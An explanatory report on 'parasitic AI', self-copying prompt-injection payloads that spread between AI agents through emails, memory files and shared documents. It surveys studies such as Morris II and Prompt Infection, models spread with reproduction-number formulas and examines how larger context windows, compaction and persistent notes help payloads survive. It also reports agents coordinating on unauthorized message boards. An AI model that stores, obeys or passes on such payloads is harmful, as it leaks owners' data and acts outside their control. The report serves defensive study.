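# How longer context, memory and autonomy in AI agents raise the ceiling on parasitic AI

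## What a parasitic AI is and what limits it

A parasitic AI is a goal-directed pattern of text that has no model weights of its own and acts only through other people's AI agents. The text contains an aim and instructions to remember it and pass it on. An agent that takes up the text becomes its host and supplies everything else: the model that plans, the tools, the accounts and the computer time. Researchers have built such texts in simulations, and at least one AI company has come across them while training its own models. OpenAI disclosed on September 25, 2026 that agents in simulated environments had copied hostile instructions into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations.

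Since the text borrows all of its abilities, what ordinary agents can do, and what their owners let them do, sets its limits.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and rules for computing with them. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its reply one token at a time. It can use only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and text outside the window does not affect the reply.

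A model alone only produces text. An agent is a model combined with a harness, the software that turns some of that text into action. When the model writes a request to open a file or send a message, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. Many harnesses also keep persistent memory, stored text that the agent can read in later sessions, and some load a startup file into the agent's instructions at the start of each session.

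In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a small agent harness modelled on OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents. Each agent ran for a set number of turns, exchanged messages with one other agent, and then lost the whole conversation and kept only its files. One file held its notes. Another held its standing instructions, which the harness copied into the model's context each time the agent started. Changing the instructions file changes how the agent behaves, though the model's weights stay the same.

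A parasitic AI can get in because the owner's request, an incoming email and the contents of a web page all reach the model as tokens in the same window. Developers mark which text comes from whom and train models to give the owner's words priority, but this is only a learned habit, and it sometimes fails. A prompt injection is text in a message, file or web page that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. The injections that OpenAI tries on its own models include fraudulent payment instructions and requests to turn off two-factor authentication (The Hacker News, 2026).

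A parasitic AI needs its host to keep the text and pass it on, whereas an ordinary injection acts once and stops. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of personal assistants that never talk to each other directly, gives an everyday example of how this could happen. Alice asks her assistant to summarize a report that contains the payload, the text that must pass from host to host. The assistant stores the payload in its memory. When Alice later asks for a handoff document, the assistant writes the payload into it, and Bob's assistant reads the document. This transfer from Alice's assistant to Bob's is one hop.

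Such a text doesn't need a human author. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) distinguish inventing a forbidden strategy from adopting one that comes from another agent. An agent that would almost never invent a particular shortcut may still follow it if it looks like work already under way. They suggest this may explain incidents in which OpenAI's agents coordinated on unauthorized message boards, though they leave open how the agents found the boards.

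### What the definition leaves out

Adele Lopez used the same name for something different in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez read hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, whose owners believed they had awakened a conscious being in their chatbot. The chatbot characters, or personas, had much in common, including a fixation on spirals, and they persuaded users to create more of them. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to produce such a persona in someone else's chatbot. They also made "spores", stored descriptions that let a particular persona resume elsewhere, sometimes on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

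Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all the cases began with OpenAI's GPT-4o. An update on March 27 fits the timing best. Some users credited the memory feature that arrived on April 10, but the rise had already begun. Lopez searched public posts by hand, so the evidence is good for describing the pattern but gives little indication of how common it was.

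In those cases, a person had to be moved by the persona to copy the seed and publish it. A parasitic AI, in the sense used here, spreads through copies that agents make. People may still pass the files along, as Alice does when she sends Bob her document, but she doesn't know about the payload or have to believe in it.

*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to Lopez's cases, treats the pattern of information as the parasite and the persona as a symptom. A persona can therefore sincerely mean well while the pattern behind it spreads at the user's expense. A pattern that depends on a person to post it spreads better if that person keeps functioning, but this pressure to spare humans disappears once agents pass the text among themselves. This is a prediction from analogy, and the essay acknowledges that it might fail because texts recombine far more freely than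 genes do and AI companies can change the environment whenever they like.

Two other kinds of self-copying AI also fall outside the definition. The first copies its own weights, so it needs machines able to run the model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* covers an Anthropic report on this kind. The second is an agent that copies the small files that define it to a server and pays for its own model access, or steals that access, as in the case described in TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. It needs a model provider but no host.

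### Nine limits

1. Room in the context window. The payload has to fit beside the host's own work, along with anything the host must read in order to act on it.
2. Persistence between sessions. If an agent forgets everything when a session ends, the payload is gone too, unless the agent has written it into persistent memory or a startup file.
3. Reach through tools. A host can touch only what its harness connects to. OpenAI's browser agent sees pages, clicks and types as its user would, and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that this makes it a more valuable target.
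4. Authority through accounts. A browser is of little use at a login page. Delegated credentials, meaning passwords, tokens or logged-in sessions, let the host act with its owner's authority.
5. Running time. An agent that stops after each reply gives the payload seconds to work with; an agent that runs in the background may give it hours.
6. The host's competence. The text can do nothing that its reader is unable to do. In one test by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents running the model DeepSeek V3.2 never got as far as recording the payload in memory, apparently for lack of ability.
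7. The host's willingness. A capable model may recognize the payload and refuse it. In the same study a short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune.
8. Accurate copying. Hosts summarize and paraphrase, so after several hops the payload may have lost its aim, its instruction to spread, or both.
9. Continued service by providers and owners. The model provider, whose computers run the host's model, can cut off access, and the owner can switch the agent off or clear its files.

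### Two ceilings

These limits set two separate ceilings, one on how many hosts a parasitic AI can hold at once and one on what it can do through each. One ceiling can be high while the other is low. A payload in ten thousand chat assistants without tools can produce a lot of text but do nothing else, whereas a payload in a single agent with access to a company's payroll could move money.

A parasitic AI that does more harm may spread less. *Persona Parasitology* describes the same trade-off in biology, where a parasite gains by taking more from its host, up to the point where the host dies before passing it on. Similarly, an agent that empties a bank account attracts attention, which may stop it from spreading. Models also resist harmful aims more than harmless ones. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 took up a payload about saving whales but resisted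 one about the supremacy of AI.

The trade-off between harm and spread is weaker than the biology suggests. The attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* could carry aims ranging from making an assistant prefer a certain soft drink to making it run software the attacker chose. Between 96 and 100 percent of infected assistants also sent files to the attacker's server, yet the payload still spread widely. The owners in that simulation never looked at what their assistants remembered, which probably matters a good deal.

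### The reproduction number

Whether a parasitic AI gains or loses hosts depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of new hosts that each host produces before the payload is removed from it:

R = c × p × d

Here c is the number of new agents that a host contacts per day, and d is the number of days before removal. The infection rate, p, is the share of those contacts after which the new agent both holds the payload and is set to pass it on. Both conditions are needed because some agents meet only the first. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, the aim reached 98 percent of assistants, but only 71 percent also kept enough of the instructions to spread it.

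In an invented example, a host contacts 4 new agents a day, 5 percent of contacts succeed, and the payload stays for 10 days. Each host then infects an average of R = 4 × 0.05 × 10 = 2 others, so starting from one host, the tenth round of infections adds 1,024. If owners find and remove the same payload after 4 days, with the same models, R falls to 4 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.8. A chain that starts with one host then reaches an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 hosts, counting the original, before it dies out. The break-even point, where R equals 1, is removal after 5 days.

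Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold as a number of contacts. A payload tends to spread exponentially if each host meets more than 1/p other agents, where p is the probability that an agent adopts the payload when it meets a host. If p is 5 percent, the threshold is 20 agents. The host in the example meets 40 agents in ten days, which is above the threshold, but only 16 in four days, which is below it. Wu and colleagues derive the same product from the mathematics of epidemics. They multiply the contact rate by the probability of adoption and divide by the recovery rate, which is the same as multiplying by the average time to recovery.

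Published values are not always directly comparable, because papers count different things. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between connected agents, multiplies five contacts by success rates of 84 and 40 percent to get 4.2 and 2.0. This is c × p for a single cycle of interaction, and it leaves out how long a host stays infected. When the calculation also assumes that owners clean 5 percent of hosts per cycle, the ratio of spread to removal is between 21 and 32.

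R also doesn't measure the first ceiling, the number of hosts. Estimating that requires the population size and the clean-up rate. With a 40 percent success rate and 5 percent clean-up, the *AgentWorm* model settles with about 95 percent of agents infected. If owners clean half of all hosts per cycle, the same formula gives about 37 percent. These figures are projections from an equation in which any agent can be reinfected, and they depend heavily on the five contacts.

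The infection spread less dramatically among simulated agents. In groups of 30, *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that assistants infected early each passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and that this number, R, dropped below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. Transmission was uneven, with 53 percent of infected assistants infecting nobody and the most infectious fifth causing 69 percent of transmissions.

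Most of the nine limits affect both R and what a single host can do, so loosening one can raise both ceilings.

| Limit | Main effect on R | Effect on what one host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | p: whether the payload fits and gets read | How much material it can work with at once |
| Persistence | d: whether the payload outlasts the session | Whether a plan can run over several days |
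| Reach | c: which channels lead to other agents | Which systems it can touch |
| Authority | c: whom its accounts can write to | What those systems allow it to do |
| Running time | c: how many contacts fit into a day | How long a job it can finish |
| Competence | p: whether it can store and pass on the payload | How hard a task it can complete |
| Willingness | p: whether it agrees to carry the payload | Which actions it refuses |
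| Accurate copying | p: whether later copies still spread | Whether later hosts pursue the original aim |
| Continued service | d: how soon someone cuts it off | Which model does the work, if any |

Multiplying three averages works only when agents are fairly alike and mix freely. Suppose R is 1.5 among one company's agents and 0.3 among another's, and the companies never exchange files. The average is 0.9, yet the payload keeps spreading in the first company. To account for this, Wu and colleagues derive R from a table that lists, for each type of host, how many new hosts of each type it produces. They did not fill in the table because that would require measurements from a working cluster of agents.

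A removal time in days also doesn't capture the whole problem, because clearing an assistant's memory leaves the payload in every document the assistant has already written. In one simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. An owner who resets the agent but keeps the files may have to reset it again.

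## 2024: self-copying prompts in assistants that forgot

Researchers built self-copying prompts before agents could do much with them. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described a simulated assistant that could read mail, look up contacts and send messages. When its user asked it to check for new mail, it found a message telling it to send that same message to every contact, and it did. Three studies from 2024 measured how well such copying worked. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, such as GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the success rates don't reliably predict how a model of December 2026 would respond to the same text. The rates are still a useful baseline for measuring how far each of the nine limits has moved.

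### How an email copies itself

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a self-copying prompt called Morris II, named after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that use old messages to write new ones. The model in such an assistant retains nothing from one email to the next, so the assistant stores every message in a database. To write an email, it retrieves the most relevant stored messages and puts them into the model's context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It measures relevance by turning each message into a list of numbers and picking the stored messages whose numbers are most similar to those of the new one.

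Morris II spread through this cycle of storing and retrieving:

1. An attacker sends Dana an email that contains the payload, and Dana's assistant stores it.
2. Days later, Erik writes to Dana about something else. To draft a reply, Dana's assistant retrieves several old emails, including the attacker's.
3. The model treats the payload as an instruction. It writes a normal reply, then adds a copy of the payload and some private details from the other retrieved emails.
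4. Dana sends the reply. Erik's assistant stores it, and Erik's mailbox now holds the payload too.

Nobody has to click a link or open an attachment, but the payload does nothing until an incoming email causes the assistant to retrieve it. Its spread therefore depends heavily on how many old emails the assistant retrieves. Cohen and colleagues varied this number in the first version of their study, which used 50 emails from one author's account. With 5 to 15 emails in the context window, the assistant retrieved the payload for only 5 to 10 percent of incoming messages, but Gemini Pro then copied it and leaked data every time. With 35 to 50 emails, the assistant retrieved the payload at least 65 percent of the time, but Gemini Pro then copied it and leaked data in 30 percent of cases or fewer, so the model's trouble with long inputs gave its users some protection. The payload spread fastest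 between these two ranges, reaching a new assistant once every two to five emails.

In a revised version, Cohen and colleagues ran 3,000 trials with Gemini 1.5 Flash on 2,000 emails, 100 from each of 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails, about 20 percent of its replies contained the payload and private data. The rate was similar when it expanded a short draft, so roughly one generated email in five could infect a new assistant. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote an email from a subject line alone, because the subject lines had little in common with the attacker's email. In a separate test, the assistant retrieved 70 percent of the mailbox. It found the attacker's email 77 percent of the time if the email opened with a description of Enron, and 20 percent of the time if it opened with general congratulations.

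The infection rate, p, is one in five only if the recipient has the same kind of assistant. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that very few people did at the start of 2024. Suppose an owner sends ten generated emails a day, each to a different person. If all the recipients have such an assistant, the host infects two others a day. If only 2 percent do, it infects 10 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.04 a day, and the payload has to stay active in the mailbox for 25 days before the reproduction number reaches 1. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, reported that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. At a rate of one in five, that would take about a hundred generated emails, all to people with vulnerable assistants.

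### Copies of copies

To test how well the payload survived repeated copying, Cohen and colleagues passed Morris II along chains of 20 employees' mailboxes, in 50 random orders. At each hop, they gave the model the email it had generated at the previous one. They counted a success only if the model reproduced the payload word for word and leaked data. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the success rate stayed above 90 percent until the eleventh hop, then fell to between 40 and 80 percent by the twentieth, depending on how many emails were in the context window. With ten emails, the success rate at the twentieth hop was nearly 100 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

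These figures assume that the assistant had already retrieved the payload at every hop, so they measure how accurately the models copied it, not how often a real chain would reach 20 mailboxes. But counting only exact copies probably understates how well the payload survived copying, since a slightly altered copy might have worked just as well.

Word-for-word copying also made Morris II easy to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares each generated email with the emails the model had just read. In their main test, it caught every copy and flagged 1.5 percent of harmless emails. On a different collection, Hillary Clinton's emails as Secretary of State, the filter at its standard setting missed about 6 percent of the copies and flagged 12 percent of harmless emails. They didn't test it against payloads designed to evade it.

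### Agents that talk to each other

Morris II could spread only with the next email, but an infection can move faster among agents that are always in conversation. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated agents running LLaVA-1.5, a small open-weight model that reads both text and images. Each agent had an album of ten images and a record of its last three exchanges. In every round, a program paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and kept a copy of the image. The researchers made tiny changes to one image so that agents would tend to choose it and then produce a particular harmful sentence.

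The researchers put this image into the album of one agent among 256. By round 16, 94 percent of the agents had produced the sentence at least once, and by round 24 nearly all had. The largest simulation had a million agents. To save computing time, the researchers started it with the image in 1,024 albums, and the image infected almost every agent before round 32. According to their formula for ideal conditions, starting with a single agent would have taken about 14 more rounds.

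The formula describes how the share of carriers, s, changes from round to round:

ds/dt = βs(1 − s)/2 − γs

Here β is the chance that a carrier infects its partner when it asks the question, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. The first term has a factor of one half because only half the agents ask questions in each round. A carrier keeps the image for an average of 1/γ rounds and asks the question in about half of them, so the reproduction number is β/(2γ). If β is no more than 2γ, the infection dies out.

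Recovery depended on album size, because each new image pushed out the oldest one. In one set of runs, 54 percent of agents were producing the sentence at round 16 when albums held two images, 88 percent when they held six, and 78 percent when they held ten. Small albums lost the infectious image quickly, and in large ones it competed with more images. Morris II worked best with a moderate amount of retrieved mail for a similar reason.

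Gu and colleagues spread the infection with an image tuned to particular models. Neither a written payload with the same purpose nor an image with instructions written on it infected any agents. The tuned image also spread through a population in which half the agents ran a different model, but the researchers had tuned it on both models. The study is therefore better evidence of how fast an infection can grow than of whether text can carry one.

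In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) got a self-copying prompt to spread between agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They simulated applications in which several agents handle a request in turn. The first agent reads an email, a PDF or a web page, and the later ones summarize, edit or write. The researchers hid the prompt in the document and tested 360 pairs of user requests and attacks. The attacks included scams, malicious links and manipulated content. For comparison, they also tested a prompt that could pass an instruction to the next agent but didn't copy itself.

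When every agent could read the whole conversation, the self-copying payload had a success rate 14 percent higher than the simpler payload with GPT-4o and 209 percent higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents saw only part of the conversation, the simpler payload rarely got past the second agent. Stealing data, however, required agents with different tools to cooperate. In longer chains with full message sharing, the simpler payload stole data slightly more successfully, probably because having to copy the payload gave each agent another chance to make a mistake. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at recognizing an attack, but once compromised it copied the payload more completely and carried out the harmful task more reliably.

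Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town where 10 to 50 agents, all running GPT-4o, talked in pairs, starting with one infected agent. The payload reached all ten agents in the smallest town after about 5 turns and all 50 in the largest after about 11. Each agent retrieved only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. The payload included text meant to influence this rating, which raised its score from 1.9 to 10 out of 10. Without that text, higher-rated memories displaced the payload and the infection died out after three turns.

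As a defence, Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. Labels alone reduced the attack's success rate by only 5 percent. A method that marks text from other agents with a special symbol still let 76 percent of attacks through once the researchers adapted the payload to it. Combining the two methods stopped every attack in the test, but these attacks were all written by hand, and automated methods might find ones that get through.

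### The baseline in 2024

| Limit | Position in the three studies |
|---|---|
| Context window | 2,048 tokens for the version of LLaVA that Cohen and colleagues used, 30,000 for Gemini Pro and 128,000 for GPT-4 |
| Persistence | A searchable mailbox, an album of ten images or a list of memories; no startup file |
| Reach | Outgoing email in Morris II; a data file and a tool for running code in the tests by Lee and Tiwari |
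| Authority | Writing as the owner, often with the owner's approval; invented personal data in the data-theft tests |
| Running time | One email, one user request or a fixed number of simulated rounds |
| Competence | With ten emails to read, about a quarter of the addresses that Gemini 1.5 Flash extracted were wrong; with a hundred, more than a third |
| Willingness | Commercial models often complied; LLaVA-1.5 took up no written payload, perhaps for lack of ability |
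| Accurate copying | 64 to nearly 100 percent success at the twentieth hop, with ten emails in the context window |
| Continued service | Untested; Google classified Morris II as intended behaviour in January 2024, then asked to meet the researchers |

The table describes research prototypes. Cohen and colleagues tested Morris II on an email assistant they wrote themselves, not a commercial one, and the other two studies took place entirely in simulation.

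### Why the copies had no plan

Morris II could not plan, because it had no record of what it had done, no way to act on such a record and no chance to see the result. The payload was the same text at every hop, so no information from one assistant could change what the next one did. The model wrote one email and stopped, and it could not check whether the recipient's assistant had acted on the payload.

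Morris II also lacked lasting control of an assistant. It affected only the emails for which the assistant happened to retrieve it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which compares attacks of this kind, distinguishes persistence that depends on retrieval from persistence that doesn't. A payload in a startup file would not depend on retrieval.

Narrow tools and permissions were just as restrictive. In the text version of Morris II, the model could change what an email said, but the email program controlled where it went. The stolen details therefore went to Dana's ordinary correspondents, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker would never receive them. An attacker could at most embarrass people or spread spam and propaganda this way. Dana could also stop the infection by reading the draft before sending it, since the leaked details were visible in the text.

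Cohen and colleagues also built a more active version for LLaVA, in which a doctored image made the assistant forward the email as soon as it arrived. The model chose the recipients from among the people who had sent or received eight recent emails, but this version could still only repeat one action. LLaVA's context window was so small that the researchers had to cut each of the eight emails to its first 256 tokens.

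In the *Agent Smith* simulations, the agents had no accounts and no tasks of their own. The researchers got them to produce commands that software could carry out, but the function those commands called was a placeholder. The album also limited how long an agent stayed infected. In some failed runs, the image kept spreading after its carriers had stopped producing the harmful sentence.

The data-theft attack by Lee and Tiwari came closest to a plan. Its payload contained separate instructions for agents with different tools and included a section where they could add what they had found. One agent read the document, another fetched the personal data and a third wrote code to send it out. But Lee and Tiwari had worked out these steps in advance, and the chain ran only when a user made a request and ended when the last agent finished. The agents in the simulated town kept talking but had no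 comparable tools.

Better models alone would not have removed these restrictions. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a hidden harmful instruction may be inert in a system without authority. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues expected self-copying prompts to appear in real products within two or three years, as companies built AI into phones, cars and operating systems. By May 2026, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) described worms that persist in agents' files and spread without human help.

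## Context windows: how much text a host can hold

Context window size was the first of the nine limits to loosen, and most of the growth came before mid-2024. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could take in about 4,000 tokens, and the standard version of GPT-4 could take in 8,192 when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By May 2024, according to TechTarget's *What Google Gemini AI updates mean for software developers*, GPT-4 could take in 128,000 tokens, Anthropic's Claude 200,000, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a million, or about 750,000 words. Google planned to offer two million later that year.

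OpenAI's windows then grew unevenly. GPT-4.1's window was about a million tokens in April 2025, but GPT-5.2's was 400,000 that December, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. By late 2026 the leading companies all offered about a million. OpenAI's developer specification *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, the direct predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 has a million, according to The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*, and so does Gemini 4 Neon, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

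The largest windows in everyday commercial use have therefore barely grown in two and a half years. Developers have advertised larger ones for a few models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with ten million tokens in April 2025. The main change since 2024 is that cheaper models have caught up. The small model Haiku 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens, while Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million for Haiku 5.5 in ordinary chat. This probably matters more for a parasitic AI than a new record would, since owners who run agents all day have good reason to choose a cheap model.

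### How much of the window a payload fills

The text files that define one OpenClaw agent, including its character and standing instructions, come to about 50 KB. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the files take up about 12,500 tokens. Suppose a payload were that long:

| Window, in tokens | A model with about this window | Share the payload fills | Tokens left over |
|---|---|---|---|
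| 8,000 | GPT-4 at its release in 2023 | 156% | None |
| 128,000 | GPT-4 in May 2024 | 9.8% | 115,500 |
| 400,000 | GPT-5.2 in December 2025 | 3.1% | 387,500 |
| 1,000,000 | Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 | 1.25% | 987,500 |

In early 2023, such a payload would not have fitted in the context window. A year later it would have fitted, but it would have noticeably hindered the owner's work. Now it would take up about one-eightieth of the window.

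Most payloads in the attack studies were far shorter than 12,500 tokens. Morris II fitted inside an email, and anyone who opened an email with 12,500 tokens of text, more than 9,000 words, would notice it. The channel between two agents can therefore limit a payload's length more than either agent's context window does.

### Why usable length falls short of advertised length

Part of the gap exists because the window has to hold the model's reply as well as its input. GPT-6 Astra's 1,050,000 tokens, for example, divide into at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. The window's size also varies by product. Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5 a million tokens in its programming tool, Claude Code, but 500,000 in chat.

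The harness uses some of the rest for its own instructions and descriptions of the tools the agent can call. Anthropic warns customers that tools and connections to other services use many tokens. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi relayed a claim that Fable 5.2's standing instructions are 950,000 characters long. That would be nearly 240,000 tokens, or about a quarter of the window, before the user typed anything. The figure is second-hand and seems high.

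The more important part of the gap lies in the model. To produce each new token, a language model assigns each earlier token a weight that determines how much it influences the result. The weights add up to one, so a longer input spreads them over more text and can leave less for a relevant sentence. Models are also trained less on very long inputs, because long documents that require connecting distant passages are rare in training data. A model may accept a million tokens and still fail to use most of them. In 2024 Ian Beaver, chief scientist at the software company Verint, told TechTarget that adding text beyond a few hundred thousand tokens generally did not improve the quality of a response.

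The MRCR test measures retrieval by hiding several nearly identical requests in a long, invented conversation, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and asking the model to reproduce the answer to a particular one. The requests are too similar for the model to find the right one by searching for a distinctive word. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 percent on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On inputs half as long, Astra scored 100 percent and Sol 91.5 percent. Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the lasting problems with long inputs.

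GraphWalks measures reasoning over a long input. The model gets a list of links between meaningless labels, long enough to fill the window, and must find which labels lie a certain number of steps from a starting point. No single passage contains the answer, so the model has to follow links scattered across the whole input. When OpenAI introduced the test in April 2025, GPT-4.1 scored about 19 percent on inputs longer than 128,000 tokens. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 96.2 percent and GPT-6 Astra 71.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. The cheaper Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2 percent on inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*.

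GPT-6 Astra can thus find almost any passage in a full window, but it makes many more mistakes than Google's models when it has to connect passages. Retrieval is enough for a payload that the host only has to find and repeat. If the payload contains a plan whose later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, the host also has to reason, and models still differ greatly in how well they do this.

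Both tests use tidy artificial text in which every question has one correct answer. A working agent's window contains failed attempts, outdated file versions and contradictory instructions, so its usable length is probably shorter than these scores suggest.

### What happens when the window fills

An agent that works for hours produces more text than any window can hold, and its harness has to make room. The process usually goes like this:

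1. Before each call to the model, the harness counts the tokens it is about to send and compares the total with a threshold. The threshold can be well below the advertised window. Claude Sonnet 5 has a million tokens in Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, but the harness acts at 500,000.
2. A simple harness deletes the oldest messages until the rest fits. Programmers call this a sliding window.
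3. A more elaborate harness gives the old messages to the model and asks for a summary, then puts the summary in their place. This is compaction.
4. The agent continues with its standing instructions, the summary if there is one, and the most recent messages.

In a sliding window, the time a payload stays depends on how quickly new text pushes it out. If W is the size of the window, S the standing text that the harness never deletes and v the number of tokens the agent adds per hour, a message stays for

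t = (W − S) / v

hours. Suppose S is 20,000 tokens and the agent adds 50,000 an hour. With a window of 128,000 tokens the payload stays for about two hours, and with a million it stays for nearly twenty. If the host meets other agents at a steady rate and nothing else removes the payload, the reproduction number also rises about ninefold. But if the session ends after an hour, the larger window adds nothing.

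In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, two small, fast models. The agents visited a hostile web page during three tasks, then worked on twenty unrelated ones. Ordinary injections disappeared once newer text filled the window, but a payload designed to renew itself stayed in it throughout.

The effect of summarizing is harder to predict, because it depends on what the model keeps. The summary may omit the payload as irrelevant, or keep its aim but drop the instruction to spread. Yang and colleagues also compared ways of carrying an agent's history forward. When the agent kept the history word for word, the attack succeeded in about 77 percent of later tasks. Rewriting the history as reflections reduced this to about 12 percent, and rewriting it as lessons learned, to between 3 and 15 percent. Compaction within a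 session rewrites the history in a similar way, so it probably removes many payloads by accident.

The payloads that survive compaction may be more dangerous. Text from a web page enters the window with some indication of its source, but after compaction the same instruction can appear in the agent's own words, in a summary it has good reason to trust. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about their 15 percent, noting that a harmful action could become a permanent rule in the agent's notes.

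This accidental protection depends on summaries losing information, and companies are working to reduce that loss. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an attempted repair failed. With GPT-6 Astra, its programming agent, Codex, can now keep notes from one window to the next, and earlier windows remain searchable. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental option in September 2026 and planned to make it the default within weeks. Anthropic likewise preserves the full chat history so that Claude can refer to it after summarizing. A payload removed from the window is then still stored, much like Morris II's payload, which did nothing in a mailbox until a search brought it back. Keeping the original text also helps owners who investigate an infection.

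### What a larger window gives the payload and its host

A longer context window lets a payload include a plan, a record of completed steps and instructions for particular programs. The host can also hold more of its owner's material at once. Morris II could leak only what was in the other emails its assistant had retrieved, whereas a million-token window can hold several thousand emails. This raises the second ceiling, on what a parasitic AI can do through each host, even if the payload stays short.

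A longer context window also holds more text unrelated to the payload. In 2024 this gave some protection, since Gemini Pro copied Morris II much less reliably when it had many emails to read. A payload in a modern agent's window is likewise mixed in with code, search results and, in some agents, a feed of social media posts. But if a model misses the payload only because the input is long, better retrieval removes this protection. A model that scores 96 percent on MRCR with nearly a million tokens is unlikely to miss a paragraph among fifty emails.

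A longer context window gives the host more evidence that something is wrong. The host can compare the payload with the owner's original request, or notice that the same odd paragraph has arrived from three different senders. According to OpenAI, earlier models sometimes treated a new message from the user as a new goal and lost track of the original request, while GPT-6 Astra keeps the broader task in view. If it also does this when it reads text from strangers, the owner's goal will be harder for a payload to replace. But comparing two passages helps only if the model tends to question the later one, and neither MRCR nor GraphWalks measures that.

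A larger context window helps both the parasite and the host, so its size alone is a poor predictor of the infection rate. The effect depends on whether the model uses the extra text mainly to follow instructions or to check them.

### Did lack of room hold back copying or skill?

The 2024 studies suggest that when copying failed, the cause was usually something other than lack of room, such as a search that didn't retrieve the payload or a model that couldn't follow it. Morris II spread by email, and Lee and Tiwari's payload spread even between agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose context window held at most about 16,000 tokens.

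In the Morris II study, the payload reached the model far more often when the assistant retrieved more old emails. The limit was the number of emails the developer chose to retrieve, since Gemini Pro's context window already had room for the larger number.

A payload that builds up skill needs more space. Suppose each host adds a 500-token note on what it tried and how it turned out, and the payload can take up a tenth of the window without disturbing the owner's work. An 8,000-token window then has room for one note, a 128,000-token window for 25, and a million-token window for 200. One note can pass on little from earlier hosts, but 200 could make up a small manual.

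A longer manual is also harder to copy. If a host retypes the notes and gets each one right 99 percent of the time, the chance that all 25 survive a hop intact is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 percent. For 200 notes, it is 13 percent. The model's output limit also restricts how much it can retype at once. *From coding to cyber defence* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Google raised its limit from 64,000 tokens to a million with Gemini 4 Argon, when the limit was 128,000 for OpenAI's models and 300,000 for Claude Opus 5.5. A host that can copy a file with a tool avoids both problems, because the model only has to write the command.

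The window also limits an agent's skill less when the agent has files. It can search a folder of notes and load only the few it needs for its current step, so it can draw on far more know-how than its window holds. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model improves its work by using its own notes and stays focused in long tasks across millions of tokens, which is more text than fits in its window. A host could presumably improve in the same way using notes that serve a payload, though none of the 2024 studies tested a payload that got better as it spread.

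The claim about skill is therefore right for early 2023, when a useful set of notes would not have fit in the context window alongside the owner's task. From 2024 on, the lack of files and search in most assistants was probably a greater obstacle than the size of the window.

### The cost of long inputs and a projection to 2028

An agent normally sends its whole window to the model again at every step. Providers make this affordable through caching, in which they store the results of processing the unchanged beginning of the input and charge less to reuse them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 for cached input. An agent that takes 100 steps with 900,000 tokens in its window sends 90 million tokens, which cost $18 at the cached price and would cost $720 without caching. A payload of 12,500 tokens accounts for 25 cents of the $18,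 so an owner is unlikely to notice it on the bill.

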